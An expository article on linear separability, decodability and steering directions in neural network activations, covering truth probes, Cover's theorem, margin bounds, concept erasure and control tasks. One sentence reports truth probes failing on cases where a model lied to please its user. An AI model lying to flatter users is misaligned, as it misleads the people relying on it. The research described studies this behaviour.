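# Linear separability, linear decodability and steerable directions: three different claims about neural network representations

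## Activations, probes and steering vectors: what the three claims are about

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers that the next layer uses. Researchers often report that a network "represents a concept linearly", meaning that some direction in the space of possible lists corresponds to a distinction such as French versus English or truth versus falsehood.

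The phrase has at least three meanings. It can mean that a flat boundary separates the lists for one class of inputs from the lists for the other (linear separability). It can mean that a simple classifier predicts the concept from new lists (linear decodability). Or it can mean that adding one fixed list of numbers to the network's own lists while it runs changes the output in the intended way (a steerable direction). Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another.

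### A network cut at one layer

We can split a network into two parts just after any one layer. The first part, the *upstream map*, turns the input x into the *activation* h, a vector with one entry per dimension of the layer. The second part, the *downstream map*, turns h into the output.

A language model takes in text, broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The models discussed here are transformers, in which every token position has its own vector that is carried from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. It begins as a fixed vector for the token. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added.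 It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers also use the vectors at earlier positions, so the vector at a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence before it.

An activation is usually the residual stream at one layer and one position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), for example, uses the last token of the text, at a layer a little under halfway through the model. Later layers also draw on the other positions, so the downstream map depends on the rest of the text as well as on the activation h.

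In its last step, a language model computes next-token probabilities from a final vector λ(x) for the context x and a vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where the dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call λ(x) the *embedding* of the context and γ(y) the *unembedding* of the token. Other papers use "embedding" for the vector with which a token enters the network. The map from an earlier layer to the output contains many nonlinear steps, and no formula this short describes it.

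### Probes, mean differences and steering vectors

True and false statements make a convenient example. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built sets of short factual sentences from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", along with sets about the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They chose simple, uncontroversial facts so that a failure to find truth in the activations would not just mean that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. The concept is "the statement is true", and each sentence has the label y = 1 if it is true and y = 0 if it is false.

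To decide which activations to examine, Marks and Tegmark asked the language model LLaMA-2-13B whether a statement placing Toronto in Canada was true, and stored the activations. They then ran the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, replacing its activations with the stored ones one position and one layer at a time. If a replacement pushed the answer from FALSE towards TRUE, that activation mattered to the output. They took h from one group of such activations, located over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it.

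A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on activations like these while the network stays fixed. It has a weight vector w and a threshold term b, computes the score w·h + b, and predicts "true" when the score is positive. Training picks the w and b that fit the labels best by some criterion. The vector w is the probe's *readout direction*.

The *difference-in-means direction* is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones. This vector points from the false cluster to the true cluster, and computing it requires no training. As Sadeghi and Becker note, it ignores how widely the activations scatter within each class. A trained probe generally accounts for that scatter, so the two vectors usually point in different directions even when they are computed from the same sentences.

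A *steering vector* v changes an activation while the network runs. The experimenter replaces h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength, and the downstream map runs on the altered activation. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as choosing a concept, computing a vector for it (often from the difference between activations on contrasting prompts) and adding that vector at chosen layers during generation. The weights do not change, so leaving the vector out restores the original behaviour. Marks and Tegmark added vectors to the activations at the end of false statements and measured how far the model's probability moved from the answer FALSE to the answer TRUE. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports how often shifting activations along a difference-in-means direction switched a model's written verdict between TRUE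 and FALSE.

An experimenter can use the same vector w both as a readout direction, in w·h, and as a steering vector, in h + αw. Adding αw to h raises the probe's score by α times the squared length of w. This follows from arithmetic for any network and any w, so the higher score is not evidence that the network's output has changed.

### The three claims in the example

With these terms, the three claims about truth come to one sentence each:

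- Truth is *linearly separable* in a given set of statements if some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on upwards) has the activations of all the true statements on one side and those of all the false statements on the other.
- Truth is *linearly decodable* if a linear probe predicts, from the activations of new statements drawn from a stated source, which are true, and does so better than a stated baseline such as guessing.
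- A direction is *steerable* for truth if adding it to the activation of a false statement shifts the model towards answering TRUE, and does so more than control vectors of the same length.

Separability and decodability concern the relation between h and the label, so anyone with a table of activations and labels could check both without access to the network. Two networks with the same layers up to the cut would give identical results, even if their later layers differed. Steerability concerns the relation between h and the output, and testing it requires running the downstream map on altered activations. The label is used only to choose the vector and to decide which change in output counts as intended.

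Marks and Tegmark presented evidence on all three claims. They plotted the activations and saw that true statements were separated from false ones, trained probes on one set of sentences and tested them on others, and intervened on the model while it ran. They concluded that large enough models "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements". That is a fair summary for the sentences they tested, but a reader who sees only this phrase can't tell which experiment supports it.

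### How one phrase came to cover all three

The idea goes back at least to word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relationship such as male to female corresponds to a roughly constant offset between the word vectors learned by a neural language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". This is a claim about parallel differences between pairs of words. It involves no classifier, and no network runs on the edited vector. The pattern was less general than the famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this kind but under 30% on a larger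 benchmark.

Lee and colleagues trace the words "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper on whether people encode numbers along a mental line. The present use became popular with *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which described "features of the input" as "directions in activation space". In its formula, each feature has a direction, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) likewise describes the hypothesis as the claim that a network encodes information as a sum of feature vectors.

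A formula of this kind describes how features enter the activation. The vector attached to a feature is its *encoding direction*, the direction in which h moves when only that feature changes. Elhage and colleagues (2022) also argue that linear encoding makes features easy for later layers to use, because a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and can therefore pick out a linearly encoded feature in one step. This makes it plausible that later layers depend on such features, but it does not establish that any particular layer depends on any particular feature. They also offer three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any of them.

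Research on probes had meanwhile developed largely without the phrase, but researchers working on steering soon adopted it. By 2026, a single statement of the hypothesis could combine the senses. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) presents it as the view that truthfulness, sentiment, refusal and similar concepts correspond to directions "that can be both probed and causally manipulated".

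Park and colleagues had already distinguished three senses of linear representation. The *subspace* reading is that the differences between matched pairs (woman minus man, queen minus king) all lie along one line, as in the work on word vectors. The *measurement* reading is that a linear probe gives the probability of a concept, for instance that the output will be in French. The *intervention* reading is that adding a suitable vector changes the output from English to French without changing other concepts. They say it is not clear in advance how these readings relate or which is right, and they prove connections between them for the final layer of a language model, under stated assumptions.

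Their division does not quite match the one between separability, decodability and steerability. Measurement corresponds to decodability, and intervention to steerability with the added requirement that other concepts stay unchanged. The subspace reading concerns differences within pairs, so it is not the same as linear separability. A hyperplane can separate two classes even when their paired differences point in many directions. Lee and colleagues add linear separability as a fourth notion, arguing that ordinary probing learns its direction and threshold from labelled examples rather than starting from a known concept vector.

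### Formation and use

Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar in December 2025 and found 11 new papers that used the term explicitly in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also sorted a selection of papers by how they used the hypothesis. Eleven reported supporting examples and six reported counterexamples. Many more, nearly forty, assumed the hypothesis to justify a linear method, such as a probe or a steering vector. Lee and colleagues' selection does not cover the whole literature.

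Ostermann and colleagues recently argued that if concepts are directions in activation space, then intervening along those directions can modify behaviour. They add that the argument needs only approximate linear structure, and they also cite the results of steering experiments. The experiments are the better support, because how a concept is represented in h does not by itself establish what the downstream map does with h. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also notes that the hypothesis is often used to motivate steering. It adds that even where a concept is linearly present, a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples may pick up other factors that happened to vary with the concept.

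Lee and colleagues separate two claims that researchers tend to conflate. The claim about *formation* is that a feature becomes linearly readable in the step from the input x to the representation h. The claim about *use* is that the model's computation depends on that feature in the step from h to the output. Probes provide evidence about formation, but testing use requires an intervention.

Lee and colleagues also doubt that the hypothesis, as usually stated, can be refuted. If it means that networks represent *all* features as directions, there are counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. But if it covers only *some* features, a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that this feature was not among them. They therefore propose that researchers specify, for every claim, the model, the location in the model (the layer and,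 where they matter, the token positions), the feature and the distribution of inputs on which to test the claim.

Experiments show why each item belongs on the list. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white were 62–75% accurate. When the experimenters redefined the feature as the player's own pieces against the opponent's, accuracy reached 99%. For truth, the layer and the dataset matter together. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on plain factual statements that were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on. When "not" was inserted into the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports probes that carried over between most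 kinds of truth but failed when a model lied to please its user. Training on all the kinds together largely fixed this failure. Based on these results, "the model represents truth linearly" could be called correct or incorrect, depending on which layer and which sentences the speaker meant.

The survey's formal definition has a clause for each claim. A feature is linearly represented at a location if, for some matrix W and offset b, Wh + b predicts the feature with an average error of at most a tolerance ε over the chosen distribution. The model *uses* that representation if a specified intervention on h produces the corresponding change in the output.

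The formation clause covers both linear separability and something close to decodability. If the distribution is a finite list of statements, the error is the share of wrong answers, and ε is zero, the clause amounts to linear separability of that list. If the distribution is a wider population and ε is below the error of a sensible baseline, the clause comes close to decodability, but it requires only that a good W and b exist, not that a probe trained on a limited sample would find them. The use clause requires that the feature be readable somewhere in h and that an intervention on h work, but the intervention need not act along the direction the probe reads from.

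## Linear separability: a property of a labelled set of points

Take n activations from one layer and give each a label y, written here as +1 for "true" and −1 for "false" instead of 1 and 0. The set is linearly separable if there are a weight vector w and a number b such that

y(w·h + b) > 0 for every activation h in the set.

The score w·h + b is positive on one side of a hyperplane and negative on the other, so its product with the label is positive exactly when h lies on the side that matches its label. A single activation on the wrong side, or on the hyperplane itself, rules out that choice of w and b. Linear programming can check whether some choice works. Candès and Sur (2018) used it in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* to check thousands of simulated points at a time.

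Many theorems leave out b and consider only hyperplanes through the origin. This loses no generality for separability, because we can append a coordinate equal to 1 to every activation and let b be the weight on that coordinate.

Multiplying w and b by ten makes every score ten times larger but doesn't change the hyperplane. If we fix the length of w at 1, the score becomes the signed distance from h to the hyperplane. The *margin* is then the smallest value of y(w·h + b) in the set, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest activation. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) describes the hard-margin support vector machine as the method that finds the hyperplane with the largest margin. The normal vector of that hyperplane is the max-margin direction.

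*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) points out that maximising the margin in the space extended by the appended coordinate also penalises a large b, so the result can differ from the max-margin hyperplane in the original space.

### Convex hulls and XOR

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Two finite classes are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls share no points.

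If a hyperplane separates the classes, every weighted average of positive points has a positive score and every weighted average of negative points has a negative score, so the classes' convex hulls cannot share a point. Conversely, suppose the hulls do not meet, and let p in the positive hull and q in the negative hull be the closest pair of points. The hyperplane halfway between them, perpendicular to p − q, separates the classes. If some positive point were closer to this hyperplane than p is, moving p slightly towards that point would shorten the distance to q, so p and q would not be the closest pair. The proof also shows that the largest possible margin is half the distance between the hulls.

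The standard example of a labelled set that is not linearly separable is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is present. The four combinations form the corners of a square, with (0,1) and (1,0) positive and (0,0) and (1,1) negative. The positive corners require w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The negative corners require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy all four conditions. Geometrically, the convex hulls of the two classes are the diagonals of the square, which cross at (½,½). *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) identifies this crossing as the geometric content of Minsky and Papert's impossibility result.

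True and false sentences can be inseparable in the same way. If the activation for a sentence about a city were just the sum of one vector for the city and one for the country, the two true sentences (Toronto in Canada, Chicago in the United States) would have the same average activation as the two false ones with the countries swapped. The hulls would then meet, so no hyperplane could separate true from false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) also uses four samples to prove that no separator exists in a toy transformer before layer normalisation, a step that rescales each activation. A separator exists after this step if the activations for true and false samples had different lengths before it. All the activations start with the same score along one particular direction, so dividing each by its length gives true and false samples different scores.

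The rescaling works because it is nonlinear. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) cannot make inseparable classes separable, because any hyperplane that separates the classes after the map corresponds to one that separates them before it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a finer version of this result in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. They consider hyperplanes that keep all of class A on one side and find the smallest number of class B members that must be on that side too. An affine map that sends different points to different places leaves this minimum unchanged.

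A very small nonlinearity is enough to make XOR linearly separable. Add a third coordinate equal to ε times the product of the first two, and the corner (1,1) rises out of the plane by ε. The classes are then separable for any nonzero ε, but for small ε the largest margin is only about ε/4. This may be relevant to language models, where probes can recover combinations as odd as "exactly one of these holds: the statement is true, the text contains 'banana'". A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggested that the network computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, and that the classes should therefore lie close to the boundary. If so, the network would make the XOR separable without using it.

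### Many directions separate the same points

A separable finite set has many separating hyperplanes. Every score is strictly on the correct side of zero, so we can tilt w slightly without changing any sign. Adding two solutions, or multiplying one by a positive number, also gives a solution. The solutions therefore form an open cone. If a separating hyperplane passes through the origin with margin γ, and no activation is longer than R, every direction within an angle of arcsin(γ/R) of w also separates the classes.

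The cone can be far wider than that. Suppose we have 300 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models. The activations span at most 300 dimensions, so at least 3,796 dimensions are at right angles to all of them. Let w be a separating unit vector within the span, and let u be a unit vector at right angles to it. Then w + 3u and w − 3u give every activation the same score as w does, so both separate the classes. The cosine between them is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions.

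"The direction that separates true from false" is therefore not well defined until someone adds a rule for choosing among the candidates. One such rule is to choose the direction with the largest margin. This excludes w + 3u, whose margin is smaller than that of w by a factor of √10 because adding 3u lengthens the vector without separating the classes further. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on common losses approaches the max-margin direction, but this is a property of the training algorithm and does not follow from separability alone.

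### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

Thomas Cover's counting theorem, published in 1965, gives the number of ways to label N points that a hyperplane can separate. The argument is older. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, traced it to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. For hyperplanes through the origin in d dimensions, the number is

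C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)],

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k objects out of N. The points must be in *general position*, meaning that any d of them (or all of them, if there are fewer) are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. When a new point is added, each separable labelling of the N existing points extends to either one or two separable labellings of all N+1. It extends to two if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because shifting that hyperplane slightly one way or the other gives the point either label. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in two ways. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this repeatedly leads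 to the formula.

Including an intercept b appends a coordinate to each point, which raises d by one. For four points in the plane, d is therefore 3, and C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings are linearly separable. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that are not separable are XOR and XOR with its labels reversed.

In 4,096 dimensions with an intercept, the number of separable labellings of N points is C(N, 4097). Up to N = 4,097 this equals 2 to the power N, so a hyperplane can separate every labelling. Algebra gives the same result, since requiring w·h + b = y at every point produces at most 4,097 independent equations in 4,097 unknowns, which always have a solution. At 4,098 points exactly two labellings fail, and at 8,194 points, twice 4,097, exactly half are separable. The separable share falls abruptly around that number, from about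 98.5% at 8,000 points to about 1.2% at 8,400.

By Cover's formula, a hyperplane can separate only about half of the labellings of 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* incorrectly gives this as a case where a hyperplane can separate virtually any configuration.

A hyperplane that perfectly separates the activations for 300 true and false statements in 4,096 dimensions is no evidence that the network represents truth. If the activations are in general position, a perfect hyperplane would also exist had we labelled the statements by tossing a coin. Failure to separate them would be more informative, because it could happen only if the activations were in special position, for example if a true and a false statement had identical activations. Real activations may lie close to a much smaller subspace, but small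 deviations from it are enough for exact separability.

By the same count, a line in the plane can separate only 89,702 of the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible labellings of 300 points. A clean split in a two-dimensional plot is therefore strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations, if the researcher chose the two dimensions without looking at the labels. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate the smallest dimension of a random subspace in which the classes remain separable. For 300 coin-toss labels, that dimension would be about 150, and a much smaller number would indicate real structure.

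Cover also asked what a separable training set implies about a new point. He called the new point *ambiguous* if some separating hyperplanes would label it positive and others negative. With an intercept, the probability that a new point is ambiguous, given a random separable labelling, is C(N, d) divided by C(N, d+1). For 300 points in 4,096 dimensions this equals 1, so the training set alone never determines the label of a new point in general position. With three times as many points as dimensions, it is still about one half. Cover concluded in the 1965 paper that ambiguity remains likely until the number of training points exceeds the capacity of the separating surfaces, which for hyperplanes is two points per adjustable weight.

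### What a large margin adds

Cover's analysis deliberately left out classes that cluster together and training methods that place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap. The margin takes both into account. A large margin on the training sample can limit the error on new activations, however many dimensions they have.

Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first bound of this kind in 1999, and Larsen and Schalburg have now established the best possible form, up to a constant factor. Suppose that no activation is longer than R and that the n labelled activations are independent samples from one distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hyperplane through the origin that separates the sample with margin γ has an error rate on new samples of at most

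c × [ln(e·m)/m + ln(e/δ)/n], where m = nγ²/R².

Here c is a fixed constant, e is the base of the natural logarithm, and γ/R must be at least 1/√n. The bound depends on how n compares with R²/γ², not on the number of dimensions. If the margin is a fifth of the radius, the first term in the brackets is about 0.29 for 300 activations and 0.017 for 10,000. The theorem does not give the value of c, so these numbers show how fast the guarantee improves but are not error rates. Larsen and Schalburg also prove a version for samples in which some points lie inside the margin or on the wrong side.

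The margin's raw size depends on the units, so it needs to be compared with R. Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies the margin by ten and changes nothing about the classes. A large vector that all activations share inflates R. Subtracting it leaves the distances between points unchanged, and the intercept absorbs the shift. The ratio γ/R still depends on the choice of coordinates. Stretching one coordinate by a factor of 100 preserves separability, as in the theorem of Wei and colleagues, but can greatly change γ/R. A larger ratio at one layer than at another may reflect only how the network scales its coordinates at those layers.

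The ratio of margin to radius should be judged against the ratio that coin-toss labels would give. If n activations of length R are at right angles to one another, the largest margin through the origin is R/√n for any labelling. The direction that achieves it is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its label, rescaled to length 1. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a margin of about 6% of the radius on 300 of them would not be evidence of structure, because coin-toss labels would give about the same. A ratio of 1/√n is also the smallest at which the theorem of Larsen and Schalburg applies. Real activations are not random vectors, so a fairer baseline is the margin on the same activations after shuffling the labels.

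The bound requires independent samples from one distribution. Three hundred sentences built from one template, with each city appearing once in a true sentence and once in a false one, are not independent. Even if a researcher drew them independently, the bound would cover only new sentences from the same template. It would not cover sentences with "not" inserted, on which some truth probes ranked false statements above true ones. It also would not show that the hyperplane separates sentences by truth rather than by another property that correlates with truth in that distribution.

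### Sample, distribution and margin

"Truth is linearly separable at this layer" can mean that a hyperplane separates the statements someone collected, or that it would correctly classify a new statement from the same source with probability 1. The second claim is about the distribution and is much stronger. If it holds, any sample is also separable with probability 1, but the distribution may not be separable even when a particular sample is.

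Candès and Sur studied a case in which samples can be separable even though the distribution they come from is not. In their model, the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, and a higher score makes the label +1 more likely but never certain, so every hyperplane misclassifies some of the distribution. Large samples are almost always separable once the ratio of dimensions to points exceeds a threshold. For balanced labels unrelated to the activations, the threshold is one half, which agrees with Cover's result. If 90% of the labels are +1, still unrelated to the activations, it falls to 0.255. In 4,096 dimensions, samples of up to about 16,000 points would then be separable, so a set with few false statements is easier to separate than a balanced one. The threshold also falls as the labels depend more strongly on the activations.

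Every separable finite sample has a positive margin, because the smallest of finitely many positive distances to the separating hyperplane is positive. Calling a sample "separable with a margin" is therefore informative only if the margin is given as a number, with a scale to compare it to. For a distribution, the phrase is informative even without a number, because a separable distribution can have zero margin. For example, if activations are spread evenly between −1 and 1 on a line and the label is their sign, the distribution is separable, but the gap between the classes in a sample shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

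Theorems assume different versions of linear separability. Soudry and colleagues' result about the max-margin direction assumes only that the dataset is separable. Shamir's bound on new data, in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020), assumes that one hyperplane separates the whole distribution with margin γ and that all points are scaled to length at most 1.

No finite sample can establish that assumption for a language model. Even a large margin on the sample gives only an upper limit on the error rate. If one statement in 10,000 lies on the wrong side, a random sample of 300 will contain none of them about 97% of the time.

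## Linear decodability: what a probe's score on new data establishes

A linear probe can make mistakes and still show that activations carry information about a concept. Suppose pairs of an activation h and a label y come from a distribution D. A linear predictor computes the score w·h + b, and a loss function assigns a penalty to each pair of score and label. The concept is *linearly decodable* on D, for that loss, if some linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a stated baseline. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) uses the best constant predictor as its baseline, which gives every activation the same score.

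An experimenter trains a probe on one sample and tests it on another. If the probe clearly beats the baseline on the test sample, a good linear predictor exists, because the probe is one. A probe that doesn't clearly beat the baseline is weaker evidence that no good linear predictor exists, because training on a few hundred activations in thousands of dimensions can fail to find one.

A claim of decodability is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution of data on which the probe is accurate. For example, the truth probes that failed on negated statements were still accurate on plain ones.

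Decodability also depends on the class of probes. On the XOR square, no linear classifier gets more than three of the four corners right, but a small network with one hidden layer can get all four. If any probe were allowed, showing that a property is decodable would establish almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input.

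The following example shows why the definition includes the loss and the baseline. Suppose that, along one coordinate, false statements follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and true statements follow the same distribution shifted up by 1. If half the statements are true, the best threshold is midway between the means and classifies 69% correctly, against 50% for guessing. If only 10% are true, the best threshold rises to about 2.7 and accuracy to 90.1%, but always answering "false" already gives 90%. The 69% accuracy is therefore better evidence of decodability, because it beats its baseline by 19 percentage points and the 90.1% accuracy beats its own by only 0.1.

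Many papers avoid this problem by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting one half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC below 0.5 means that negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones. For the two bell curves, the AUROC is 0.76, whatever the share of true statements.

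### Why the class means decide

Belrose and colleagues proved that if the two classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor under any convex loss. A loss is convex if the penalty for an average of two scores is never more than the average of their penalties. The usual training losses for probes are convex.

To see why, suppose we replace every activation with the mean of its class. A linear predictor's score on a class mean is its average score over that class. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the replacement cannot raise the expected loss. If the class means are equal, all activations become the same vector and get the same score. The predictor's original expected loss was therefore at least as high as that of some constant predictor.

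The converse holds for log loss, or cross-entropy, the standard loss for probes. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean activations of the positive and negative classes, and p the share of positives. The best constant predictor gives every example the probability p. Starting from there, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to w is

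−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the means differ, a small step along the difference-in-means direction lowers the loss. Under log loss, then, a concept is linearly decodable exactly when its class means differ. This isn't true of every convex loss. With the hinge loss used in support vector machines, a linear probe may not beat a constant prediction when the difference in means is small and one class is much rarer than the other.

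The theorem also gives a way to remove a concept. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the activations as little as possible while making the class means equal. After Belrose and colleagues applied it to the language model BERT's activations on short biographies, logistic regression could predict the gender of the person described no better than chance.

Accuracy and AUROC are not convex losses, so the theorem does not cover them. In the XOR square, both classes have the mean (½,½), yet a line can reach 75% accuracy by putting three of the four corners on the correct side. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can also have an AUROC other than 0.5 when the class means are equal. They add that logistic regression, fitted to its optimum on such data, gives every example the same score. An ordinary probe would therefore miss any remaining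 linear signal.

They also warn that equal means in the data used for erasure do not guarantee equal means in new data. Conversely, a probe's gain on its training data is no evidence of decodability, because the class means in a finite sample almost always differ a little, even when the labels are assigned by coin toss.

### From a margin to a difference in means

The theorem connects decodability to separability. Suppose that a hyperplane separates the whole distribution with margin γ, and that w has length 1. Every true statement has a score of at least γ and every false statement a score of at most −γ. The same holds for the averages:

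w·μ₁ + b ≥ γ and w·μ₀ + b ≤ −γ.

Subtracting gives w·(μ₁ − μ₀) ≥ 2γ. Because w has length 1, the two means must be at least 2γ apart. They can be exactly 2γ apart, as with 300 activations of length R at right angles to one another, 150 in each class. The largest margin is then R/√300, and the means are 2R/√300 apart.

A distribution can also be separable with zero margin. Positive scores still average above zero and negative scores below zero, so the means still differ. Linear separability on a distribution therefore implies linear decodability on the same distribution, and every separating direction makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the difference-in-means direction. Separability of a sample guarantees neither result on new data, since by Cover's theorem a hyperplane can usually separate a small sample with random labels.

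The two bell curves show that decodability does not imply separability. Their means differ, so a linear probe beats a constant guess. But both curves extend over the whole line, so every threshold misclassifies some true statements and some false ones. For balanced classes with means d standard deviations apart, the best accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This gives 52% for d = 0.1, 69% for d = 1 and 98% for d = 4. All three count as decodable, so calling a property decodable means little unless the accuracy is also reported.

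### What a high score can reflect besides the concept

If the activations linearly encode one property, any label correlated with it is also linearly decodable. In the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, chest tubes were strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. Suppose a network's activations depend on the diagnosis and carry no further information about tubes. Let β be the share of collapsed lungs among patients with a tube minus the share among patients without one. The difference in mean activations between patients with and without a tube is then β times the difference between patients with and without a collapsed lung. Unless β is zero, a linear probe will predict tubes better than a constant prediction does.

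He and colleagues also calculate the AUROC of predicting tubes from the diagnosis alone, which is ½ + |β|/2. If 80% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung and 20% of the others did, β would be 0.6 and the AUROC 0.8. A probe that scores higher than this must be using information beyond the diagnosis. A probe that scores lower may still be using such information, so they also measure AUROC separately among patients with the same diagnosis.

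That comparison changed the result. After LEACE equalised the overall means, classifiers trained on the X-ray embeddings predicted tubes worse than the diagnosis alone did. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, classifiers could still detect tubes.

In language, the identity of a word is often the confounding property. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. They then built a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and using that tag wherever the word occurred. They drew the tags so that each was about as common as in the real data. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognising each word and recalling the tag it memorised for it. Shuffling the labels of individual examples would not test for this kind of memorisation, because nothing could then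 predict the labels of new examples.

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They also ran the probes on an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's learned word vectors as input.

| Activations | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
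| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but far better at memorising random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo's activations than the linear probe's. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags. Limiting its weight matrix to rank 10 lowered its accuracy on random tags to 64.0%, but lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.2 points.

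The untrained network scored within a percentage point of both ELMo layers. Parts of speech are linearly decodable from its activations, but training on context cannot be the reason. On the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a bilinear probe reached 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. That 9.8-point gap is much better evidence that training contributed something.

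Selectivity is also an imperfect measure, because it depends partly on how easily a probe can read word identity from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random word tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task is due to the probe alone. The table supports this doubt, because the same type of linear probe scored from 65.2% to 75.7% on the control task, depending on which activations it received.

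A control task should match the likely confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, so that position could not explain a difference in scores between real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focused on scored higher with the real labels, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

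### The choice of label

The Othello probes that Lee and colleagues describe reached 99% accuracy with the labels "mine" and "yours", against 62–75% with black and white.

The labels "black" and "white" contain the same information as "mine" and "yours" once we know whose turn it is. A black piece is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. Colour is therefore the XOR of ownership and turn. If the activation is a sum of one vector for ownership and one for turn, a linear probe can classify ownership perfectly but can get colour right in at most three of the four combinations of ownership and turn.

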